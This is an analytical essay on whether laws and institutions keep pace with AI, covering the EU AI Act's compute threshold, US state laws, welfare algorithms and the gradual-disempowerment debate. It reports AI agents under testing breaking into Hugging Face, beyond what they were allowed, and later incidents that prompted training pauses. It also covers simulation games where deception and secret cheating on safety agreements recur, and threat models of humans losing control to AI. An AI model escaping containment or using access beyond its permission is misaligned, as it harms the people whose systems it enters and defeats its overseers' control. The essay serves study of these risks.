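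Actual counts are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a database of AI models, lists 33 above 10²⁵ and another 22 that it can't rule out. The newest models listed came out around the middle of 2025. Kumar and Manning's medians rise from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later, which implies about 34 by mid-2025, so their forecast was on track then. This match gives the forecast less support than independent data would, because they built it from Epoch's data. Their other check covered 2020 to 2023, the same years from which they had taken their trends.

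Regulators can't always tell whether a model is above the computation threshold. Many developers don't publish how much computation they used, so Epoch often has to infer it from a model's test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models whose computation was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Twelve of the 33 models have estimates within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold, though Epoch had better information for some of them. The AI Office can demand the true figure from a developer, but it first has to suspect that the model is close to the threshold.

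The law binds fewer than the forecast 77 models because developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* explains. Subtracting the 33 models on Epoch's list leaves roughly 44 that would have to comply by the end of 2026. Some of those may never be sold in Europe, and the Act may not cover video generators. However, a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own, and neither forecast counts such cases.

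When the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan. Even on the smaller figure, there were more models than people available to examine them.

### Capable models below the line

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they let developers build equally capable models with less computation than the rules cover. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Epoch researchers, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. At that rate, a developer could match it 16 months later with about 5 × 10²⁴, half the amount that triggers the EU's rules. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, according to its developers,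 and did better than the original GPT-4 on many standard tests.

A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer while it answers, and this doesn't count as training.

The same fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far from the most advanced, while missing some that are as capable as those that worried legislators in 2023. No new number would correct both problems. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would cut the forecast for 2026 from 77 models to 24, but a greater number of capable models would fall below it. Lowering it would cover more of those capable models, but also more of the less advanced ones.

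Kumar and Manning consider tying the line to the largest model so far, which would work a little like indexation. A rule covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest would catch about 15 a year throughout the period they studied, a number a regulator could plan for. But with Grok-3 as the largest, the line would be at 4.6 × 10²⁵, and a new model the size of GPT-4 would be exempt. That exemption makes sense if the main danger comes from abilities no earlier model had, but a model that can help someone make a weapon remains just as dangerous after others overtake it. Kumar and Manning recognise this and say the choice depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of computation or from being close to the frontier.

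### Who can move the number

EU lawmakers expected the threshold to go out of date. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend it "when necessary", and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, a measure that it writes itself under powers in the original law. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments.

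Gridlock usually blocks corrections, but under this procedure a correction takes effect unless a large majority opposes it. The Commission also has a stronger position than the American agency that tried to apply old pollution thresholds to carbon dioxide, because the law expressly lets the Commission change the number.

Even so, the threshold was still 10²⁵ in September 2026, two years after the Act entered into force. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, while work on the other criteria for systemic risk was "de-prioritised". By April, outside experts and some EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*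 (2026).

In a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, Bertin Martens of the Brussels think-tank Bruegel argued that hundreds of models would cross the threshold in the next few years and that nobody knew how the AI Office would supervise them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the EU's AI Act, defended it in October. She said that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that a scientific panel of 60 experts advises on the Act.

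The Commission's delay looks more like that of the landfill's legislature, which knew about the fee but spent that year's session on schools, than like a veto player protecting a gain. The Commission may also have a reasonable motive for waiting, since companies want to know which rules will apply before they start an expensive training run, and a threshold that changed every year would make that harder.

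The Act has other ways to correct mistakes. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, which would let outsiders see how the rule's coverage had changed. But deciding case by case takes staff time, and the more models cross the threshold, the less time the AI Office has to look for dangerous ones below it.

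California gave its regulators less power. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the law's definitions still fit, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass and the governor sign. But California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which keeps most small companies out however many models are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Inflation will also lower the real value of that revenue threshold, but far more slowly than training runs grow.

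### Europe's postponement

The EU has been quicker to delay its rules than to update them. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to apply. It postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts.

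This was a decision rather than drift, but it was made partly because of a failure of control. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the technical standards companies needed were late, as were some of the national enforcement authorities. When legislators set the date in 2024, they assumed both would be ready. Under the original timetable, companies would have had duties by 2026 that they had no agreed way to meet.

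Each month of delay adds to the number of high-risk systems that can stay outside these rules permanently. A system on the market before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with an exception for systems meant for public authorities. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool to private employers in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it outside these rules if it leaves the design alone.

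Two critics of the package want different laws, but both object that the EU postponed the date without fixing the problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU didn't use the delay to fix the law. Mario Mariniello, also of Bruegel, told the Taiwanese reporters that loosening the rules had weakened the Act without correcting its faults, and wouldn't help Europe catch up with the United States.

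The package also tightened some rules. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of others without their consent. From 2 December 2026, less than a year later, the Omnibus bans AI systems that generate such images or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the AI Office also gained powers like those of competition regulators, including inspections and daily penalties.

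The AI Office used its older powers almost at once, sending its first formal requests for information in late August (on the 24th, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Besides the questions about training data, it asked some leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

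### The pace of the law and the pace of AI

How much AI changed while these rules took shape depends on the measure. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Epoch combines results from many tests into a single score, its Capabilities Index.

| Stage of the EU's rules | METR's estimate for a leading model | Epoch's index for a leading model |
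|---|---|---|
| Negotiators agree on 10²⁵, December 2023 | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) | 126 (GPT-4) |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin, August 2025 | 3.6 hours (GPT-5) | 150 (GPT-5) |
| Enforcement begins, August 2026 | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, released in September) |

METR's figures suggest that AI changed greatly between the agreement on the EU's AI rules and their enforcement. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the length of task AI can complete had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. Others later estimated a doubling time of about four months. At that slower rate, the length would double four more times during the 16 months by which the EU postponed its main high-risk duties, from 16 hours to more than six working weeks.

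METR corrected an error in March, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and it says that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Most of the tasks are also in software, and a model that succeeds half the time isn't ready to do a job unsupervised. Epoch's index has risen more steadily, by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. Neither measure shows how much AI changes the effects of a particular rule, which matters most for drift. For example, a model twice as good at programming may not change the effects of a law on credit scoring.

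Parliament and the EU governments kept up with AI in one respect, because they added a chapter on general-purpose models that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act didn't have. But the Act became law more than three years after it was proposed, and the AI Office could fine a developer only after five. That is at least as slow as the law in the fast-drift example.

### Washington, the states and the laboratories

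Congress has passed very little legislation on advanced AI. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made by AI. As in Europe, legislators acted quickly on a harm that was easy to see and hardly anyone would defend. They didn't agree on general rules for powerful models, or on stopping states from writing their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

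Several states have passed their own AI laws. Illinois barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, effective January 2026, and banned AI systems from providing therapy. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to follow safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect in January 2027, about 18 months after the legislature's vote. These laws are better described as filling gaps where no rule existed than as repairing drift. Like the state minimum wages, they protect people in some places but leave national rules unchanged.

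In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The AI companies themselves responded fastest. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until the end of August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.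 In late September OpenAI paused training again after further incidents, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved a model planned for October.

These pauses took days or weeks to put in place, whereas a law takes years, because each needed only one company's agreement. They also lasted only as long as the company wanted. The companies met part of the test of control used here by noticing a problem and acting in time. But the executives who decided had a large financial interest in the result, and no legislature had authorised them to decide for everyone else.

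In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the AI industry to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies and creating an exemption from competition law so that rivals could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that much of what he proposed had become law in Europe in August 2025. This weakens the claim that governments can't act on powerful AI at all, but it doesn't show that the European rules work, since the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only six weeks when she wrote.

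### Welfare algorithms that stayed on course

Governments also use AI themselves, and a public programme can change when an algorithm takes over decisions that officials used to make. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, compared six such systems. He uses "drift" in his own sense, for a system that shifts from helping people towards policing them, even if someone changes the rules along the way. Some of his cases are closer to conversion, and in Illinois the state wrote the new arrangement into law. But he also asks why some systems didn't shift, a useful question that studies of policy drift tend to neglect.

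Dedyaev's worst case is MiDAS, a system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment insurance. The state used it to accuse about 40,000 people automatically, many of them falsely, and demanded repayment with penalties. One administrative decision put the system into use, but undoing the damage took nine years by his count, with lawsuits, a change in the law, a ruling by the state's Supreme Court and a $20 million settlement.

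Los Angeles County used a similar kind of prediction to find people at risk of becoming homeless and offer them help. The county was under heavy pressure to show results, since California had spent $24 billion on homelessness in five years while the problem grew. Yet over four years Dedyaev found no movement towards control. He attributes this to four features:

- If the system makes a mistake, the government pays for it by helping someone who might have managed alone.
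- People use the prediction to inform their judgement, and it has no force as a decision.
- No law ties anyone's entitlement to the algorithm's output.
- Outside researchers evaluate the programme continuously.

In a fifth case, Washington State wrote into statute that its programme for young people leaving foster care is meant to support them, and the legislature strengthened it twice through ordinary bills.

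Noticing a problem can do little to fix it. Officials running New York's unemployment system claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion of fraud, but the state's auditor found that they couldn't document the figure. The auditor couldn't make them change anything, and a bill that would have required changes passed one chamber but never got a vote in the other. In Pennsylvania, nine years of outside evaluations, press investigations and federal scrutiny didn't change the main features of a child welfare system, for better or worse.

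Six cases can't establish general laws. Dedyaev coded them all himself, and the Los Angeles results are still preliminary. His sources are richest where people fought over a system, so he may have missed quiet changes. A more basic problem is that the Los Angeles and Washington programmes only offered help. They had no penalties to misuse, so they are poor tests of whether good design can restrain a system that can penalise people.

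His most practical finding is that officials have a reason to look for mistakes and correct them when a wrong prediction costs the government money. In Michigan, the errors cost unemployed people money instead. Each of them had to discover the error and prove it, and the penalties they paid counted as a success for the system.

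## Arguments and simulations about AI and the loss of control

In Los Angeles, officials had a reason to look for mistakes because the county paid for them. Governments look after their citizens for a similar reason. When citizens do badly, the state collects less tax and finds fewer people to staff its offices. Some researchers fear that AI will weaken this connection until elected institutions control very little. Others are more hopeful, partly because of gridlock itself.

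### Why many vetoes might protect people

Much of the fear of powerful AI is that it could pursue one aim without restraint and do great damage if that aim were even slightly wrong. A dictator could do the same. A government with many veto players can hardly pursue a single aim, because its laws have to satisfy people who want different things. A mistaken policy also advances slowly enough for someone to object. Alexander Hamilton defended the American president's veto in 1788 partly on these grounds, arguing that preventing bad laws was worth the loss of a few good ones.

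Such a government is also hard to capture. Suppose an AI company wants a law shielding it from lawsuits, and it has a one in five chance of winning over each veto player. If there are four veto players and its chances with each are independent, its chance of winning over all four is only one in 625. An AI system that had learned to manipulate politicians would face the same kind of odds.

### The brake works only on rules

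Veto players can stop a new law, but their vetoes don't stop employers from replacing workers or developers from training larger models, so old laws can drift.

If the company already likes the way things are going, it only has to prevent a law. For that it needs just one of the four veto players, and its chance of getting at least one is about 59%. Vetoes protect people from anyone who has to change a rule to harm them, but they also make it harder to stop someone who can do harm under the existing rules.

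The protection is weaker than it sounds even against abuse of power, because a president can often act alone. The Asterisk magazine essay *AI policy must fail gracefully* points out that the Biden and Trump administrations both relied heavily on executive action for their AI policies. One of its examples is the Defense Department's attempt, which required no vote in Congress, to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its guardrails against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

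### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues have a more radical worry than drift. They set it out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which they also presented at a machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose influence over their own societies even if AI improves only step by step and no AI system ever tries to seize power. The argument has roughly six premises:

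1. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today. Votes and purchases are part of the reason, but so is need. States depend on people to work, pay taxes, run offices and fight.
2. AI will become a more competitive substitute for people in almost all of these roles, including decision-making, art and even companionship.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to make the substitution, since those that hold back will lose ground to those that don't.
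4. Institutions that need people less will have less reason to serve them, even if people keep their formal rights.
5. Losses in one area will spread to others. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping opinion, which makes it harder for voters to use the state against them.
6. The process may become irreversible, because people would need the influence they have lost in order to win it back.

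The fourth premise matters most for a question about control. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. A general strike that stops a tenth of this activity costs the government 8% of its revenue. If AI companies later supply 90% of the revenue, the same strike costs it only 1%. Nobody has touched the right to strike, but strikers have an eighth of the leverage they used to have. (The numbers are invented.)

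Oil states offer some evidence of how a government that lived on AI revenue might treat its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes this comparison, arguing that rulers who live on oil revenue have less need of their citizens. It recommends taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to look after people. But it weakens the comparison by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich countries that spend heavily on their citizens and give them little say in government. They are better evidence that a government can rule without its citizens' consent than that it will let them starve.

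Norway also grew rich on oil but stayed a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when oil companies made their first big find there in 1969. Today's democracies would start more like Norway than Saudi Arabia. However, most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, so Norway is not a test of what happens to a democracy that no longer needs its people's labour.

The third premise could hold even before AI can replace people outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, competition will spread that kind of work through the economy. The study also notes that deferring to an assistant isn't necessarily harmful, just as following a doctor's advice isn't.

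The first premise may overstate how well institutions worked before AI. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that accounts like this one assume institutions work well at first and treat their decline as a later effect of AI. The history of American labour law supports the objection, since Congress had lost control of the law's effects decades before AI could have been the cause.

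### What ordinary drift leaves intact

Part of this argument is policy drift applied to political rights. A right is a rule, and its outcome is the influence it gives people. If a vote or a strike counts for less because the government no longer needs its citizens, the outcome has changed even though the rule has not. Something similar has happened to the British monarch's role in lawmaking. Every bill still requires royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708.

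Ordinary drift, though, leaves institutions able to correct it. Congress has not raised the federal minimum wage since 2009, but it could do so next month if enough members agreed, and employers would have to pay it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that would also weaken the power to make corrections. People might notice a bad outcome and agree on a remedy, but find that the bodies responsible for carrying it out no longer answered to them.

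*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their practical influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Influence here means the ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. On this definition, a society that handed most of its work to AI would not be permanently disempowered if it could still take the work back.

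### Would everyone lose power, or most people?

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how small groups might use AI to seize power, replied in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He accepts that wages might vanish, but argues that people would still own companies and their AI systems and would receive the income. Even if AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax away more than half of it. He therefore expects power to end up with a few people, which he considers a serious danger, but he doubts that they would then lose it too. He says there might be only a few dozen of them, with truthful AI advisers to warn them and strong reasons to cooperate. He guesses that a future in which AI does what its developers want, but nobody has any power, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

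Kulveit replied in *Also very rough response*, arguing mainly that formal ownership can stop being real power. For example, the British tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its predecessors collected customs for the Crown from about the thirteenth century. The monarch once had a large say in those taxes and could spend the proceeds, but now has neither power. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. Another participant in the exchange added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

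A third participant objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. This is a good objection to the idea that people will fail to notice their own disempowerment. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a formal power can lose its practical force, because royal assent did.

Davidson's version is still a problem for legislatures. If a few dozen people controlled most of the economy, elected institutions would have lost control over outcomes even though humanity had not.

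Many other replies pass the problem from one institution to another. People who worry about the economy are told that the state can regulate it, and those who worry about the state are told that voters and public opinion will keep it honest. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* grants that each answer is reasonable alone, but points out that AI would reduce reliance on people in all these areas at once. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, gives this kind of answer, saying that the remedies for disempowerment will be political because people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues already grant that people may keep those formal powers.

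### Could a large enough shock break the gridlock?

In the models of blocking, legislators agree more readily to correct a large change than a small one, so rapid change from AI might force them to act. The Asterisk essay argues that crises can overcome inertia in Congress and cites two pandemic laws as bipartisan examples, but one of them, the American Rescue Plan of 2021, passed with no Republican votes. The relief act of March 2020, worth about $2 trillion, is a better example because the Senate passed it 96 to 0 less than two weeks after the president declared a national emergency.

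The pandemic obviously hurt nearly everyone at once. AI could cause a similar shock, and recent AI accidents have already changed what some people are asking for. In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the research institute LawAI (2026) co-hosted a public discussion of such failures in AI containment. Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's head of US policy, said that voluntary company reports had proved insufficient and called for mandatory incident reporting before the next major incident.

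A shock does less to break gridlock if the people who gain from AI also gain political influence. Suppose the outcome starts half a unit short of the blocking pivot's ideal and moves towards it by one unit a year. It should reach that ideal in six months, after which the pivot will want a correction. But if the industry spends enough on elections to move the pivot's ideal by one unit a year in the same direction, the outcome never catches up and no law passes. Faster change helps break the gridlock only if the outcome moves faster than the industry can move the pivot.

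Gradual disempowerment may also produce few shocks. An office that replaces one clerk in twenty every year gives nobody an emergency to respond to.

### Will the losers fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that scenarios of gradual decline treat people as onlookers. He says that the many feedback loops Kulveit and colleagues describe all make matters worse, and that none shows harm provoking a reaction that slows it. He expects workers and political movements to organise early, because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI.

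He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls its economy much more tightly than either. If people kept more influence in some countries, the others would at least have examples to copy.

His historical examples are less encouraging than his argument. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines from 1830, but he concedes that the direct impact was often short-lived. Parliament responded to the textile workers by making machine-breaking punishable by death.

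Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, when they won limits on the use of AI after a strike of nearly five months. They had leverage because the studios needed scripts. A strike by people AI has already replaced would cost their former employers nothing. In the American social policy cases, too, whether Congress acted did not depend on whether the people who lost out organised.

Jedlička expects people whose jobs depend on AI to organise too, with money from AI companies, and to defend the industry against its opponents. He also reports that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to prevent a revolution. Soldiers and police have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, but a government with automated forces would no longer depend on their consent. This suggests that people will have the most leverage early on, while employers and governments still need them.

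### Does slow adoption buy enough time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known advocates of the view that institutions can adapt, made their case in *AI as normal technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity, whose effects were profound but took decades to arrive. They describe four stages through which AI comes to affect society, each with its own speed limit: researchers develop a new capability, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt.

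Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the thesis that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it, so society has many chances to intervene. They think this would hold even for AI that improved itself, because most obstacles to its use lie outside the technology. As evidence that people adopt AI slowly, they mention that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models almost a year after developers first released them.

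Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can foresee AI's social effects, and they aren't predicting a quiet few years. They think governments should therefore concentrate on resilience, the ability to absorb surprises and adapt to them. They also say that a disappointing or impressive new model should not change anyone's mind about their thesis, which concerns adoption. That is consistent, but it means that only evidence about adoption and its effects could refute the thesis, and that fast progress on AI tests, such as METR has measured, could not.

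Even if AI spreads slowly, the change could still be fast for a legislature. If it took twenty years to spread through the economy, Congress would have only a little longer than it took to reform health insurance after Clinton's plan, and about half the time it has spent failing to revise labour law. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor use American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost, to show that institutions slow down adoption. But the same institution has failed to fix a problem that everyone can see. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that reforming such institutions is much less certain than getting individuals to change their habits.

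Who can intervene when AI is deployed also matters. A hospital or bank can decline to buy an AI system, but each decides alone and faces pressure from competitors. A legislature that wants to slow adoption usually has to pass a law, which veto players can block.

The Hugging Face break-in challenges the claim that harm comes only from deployment, because OpenAI was still testing the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that letting agents use tools on a network is a form of deployment. But then the company made the relevant decision internally, when outsiders had hardly any chance to intervene.

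Narayanan and Kapoor return to AI's dangers in another essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. It responds to a critic who agrees that AI's economic effects look normal so far, but thinks that cyberattacks and biological weapons justify restricting what companies may release. They prefer measures that make society more resilient without such restrictions, and discuss why governments have been reluctant to pay for these measures. If that reluctance continues, institutions won't use the time that slow adoption gives them.

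### Can AI help governments keep up?

AI might also speed up lawmaking. Governments have begun to use it for this, with mixed results. In 2025 British officials used an AI tool to sort more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and said it found nearly the same themes as people did. In the summer of 2025, The Washington Post reported that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had used an AI tool to reach decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. An employee told the newspaper that the tool had made several errors about what the law required. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini, and that its top lawyer wanted rules that were good enough rather than perfect.

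The main thing reformers of American social policy lacked was a coalition, and faster drafting doesn't produce one. AI could do more to help people notice drift. A program could search a country's statutes for fixed dollar amounts, compare each with the change in prices since legislators last voted on it, and publish the results every year. Legislators would still have to agree on what to do, and lobbyists would have AI too.

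Monitoring can also falsely reassure people if it measures the wrong thing. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that companies can comply better with AI rules while the harm moves somewhere the rules don't reach. He offers arguments rather than data, but his distinction between compliance and outcomes is the one that matters for drift.

A more original idea is to make a law's starting date depend on AI progress. Two writers for LawAI, one who generally favours regulation and one who prefers a light touch, propose an "automatability trigger". Legislators would pass a safety rule now, but it would take effect only once AI had made compliance cheap. In their sample text, a ban on exporting AI models with dangerous capabilities would begin a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models with error rates of at most 1%, at a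 price of at most $10,000 a test.

This is a clever answer to the problem of promises that veto players can't keep. Opponents of regulation get a delay, and supporters get a law that has already passed by the time it is needed. It would also be less sensitive to the speed of AI progress than a fixed date. But if 20 models out of 10,000 were dangerous, a test with 1% error rates would find nearly all of them and also flag about 100 harmless ones. And nothing in the sample text forces the Secretary to make the finding, so, as the two writers admit, an administration that disliked the rule could delay it well beyond what legislators intended.

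Kulveit and colleagues worry that politicians will rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Davidson thinks this would be good if the AI were well aligned, since it could be more competent and less selfish than people. Kulveit asks whom it would be aligned with. He argues that if government AI systems served the state as an institution, officials would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally, a republic could turn into a dictatorship.

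### What happened in 43 games

Researchers have also explored these questions through role-play. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu, racing to build an AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns that recurred across 43 games, nearly 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

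Government policy in the games was usually slow and reactive, and instability tended to grow. States and the public were always dealing with the effects of the last generation of AI, unless they regulated the pace of progress or invested in anticipating what came next. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams found it hard to cooperate and usually did so only when a government forced them to, by partnering with companies or nationalising them. Deception was common even then. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, and sometimes a losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying it. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

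This seems to resemble the fast-drift example, in which a legislature acts only after the outcome has moved a long way. But the games are weak evidence for fast drift. The findings come from what the three lead facilitators recalled in structured interviews with an independent expert. Teaching people about catastrophic risks from AI is one of the game's stated purposes, so the facilitators may remember the alarming games best. The game also assumes a race towards transformative AI, and its designers decided how quickly AI improves and what governments can do about it. A slow government might therefore reflect the rules of the game more than the players' behaviour.

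The players may also have portrayed leaders inaccurately. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other, which gives some reason to doubt the players' portrayal of the Chinese leadership.

A better test would vary one thing at a time. For example, researchers could run the same game with one, three and five veto players in each government, and record how far outcomes moved before the players agreed on a response. For now, the games are more useful for suggesting problems, such as secret cheating on a safety agreement, than for estimating how likely those problems are.

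### Preparing to act later

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI accept that nobody knows what AI will require of governments, and they propose to prepare for that uncertainty. They call their approach radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now, but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they would need to respond to many different futures. The proposal rests on four assumptions:

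- AI could plausibly bring about a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to capture its benefits and limit its risks.
- A technology so important to national security will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the AI exists.

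A hypothetical example shows why the last assumption matters. Suppose an inspectorate takes four years to build, and dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years. If the government starts today, the inspectorate has a 60% chance of being ready in time. Starting in three years lowers the chance to 30%, and waiting until the danger appears lowers it to zero.

The proposal fits well with the case for delegating early, before veto players know whom a change will favour. It also requires relatively little of legislators, since they don't have to settle how strictly to regulate AI.

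Drift is the most serious problem with keeping options open, because outcomes and the balance of power change while governments wait. New York City's power to limit ride-hailing lost much of its value while the city waited, and the power to regulate AI could too, as AI companies grow richer and more people depend on their products.

The new powers would also need someone willing to use them. The Asterisk essay warns that laws that depend on a cooperative president are brittle, and President Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order supports this. The essay suggests spreading authority more widely. Under a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, for example, an employee who suffered retaliation could go to federal court if the Labor Department had not decided her case within 180 days. Congress could also revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which gave members independent technical advice from the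 1970s until they defunded it in 1995. The essay acknowledges that spreading authority can also slow down a government trying to do something useful.

The opposite danger is that a future government will use its new powers too eagerly. A president who wanted to punish critics or help friendly companies could use an agency that had detailed knowledge of every large AI project. Courts and legislators could restrain the agency, but the more they did, the more slowly it could respond to surprises. Winter and Bullock's approach might still be worth these risks, particularly for measures such as incident reporting, which give governments information without much new power.

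### Where the disagreement lies

Almost all of these writers want people to keep meaningful influence over their institutions. They disagree on four questions of fact, and observers could collect evidence on each.

| Disputed point | Hopeful expectation | Worried expectation | Evidence worth collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | AI spreads over decades | Competition forces rapid substitution | How soon employers change whom they hire after a capable product appears |
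| Visibility | People see the loss coming and organise | Each step looks like an ordinary improvement | Whether officials can measure a programme's outcomes without help from the company that runs its software |
| Reversibility | Governments can withdraw AI from a role | Staff and skills disappear, and nobody can take over | Whether agencies can run for a week with their AI systems switched off |
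| Bargaining power | Voters, workers and owners keep their leverage | States and companies no longer need most people | The share of tax revenue that comes from people's work, and whether strikes still win concessions |

Bargaining power affects the other three. People who still have it can recover from a change they noticed late, as Americans without health insurance partly did, while those who have lost it gain little from noticing early. Reversibility comes next, because even a government that wants to obey its voters can't do so if nobody remembers how to run the programme without AI. Michigan took nine years to undo the damage from its fraud-detection system, even though it still had working courts, independent lawyers and a legislature that could change the law.
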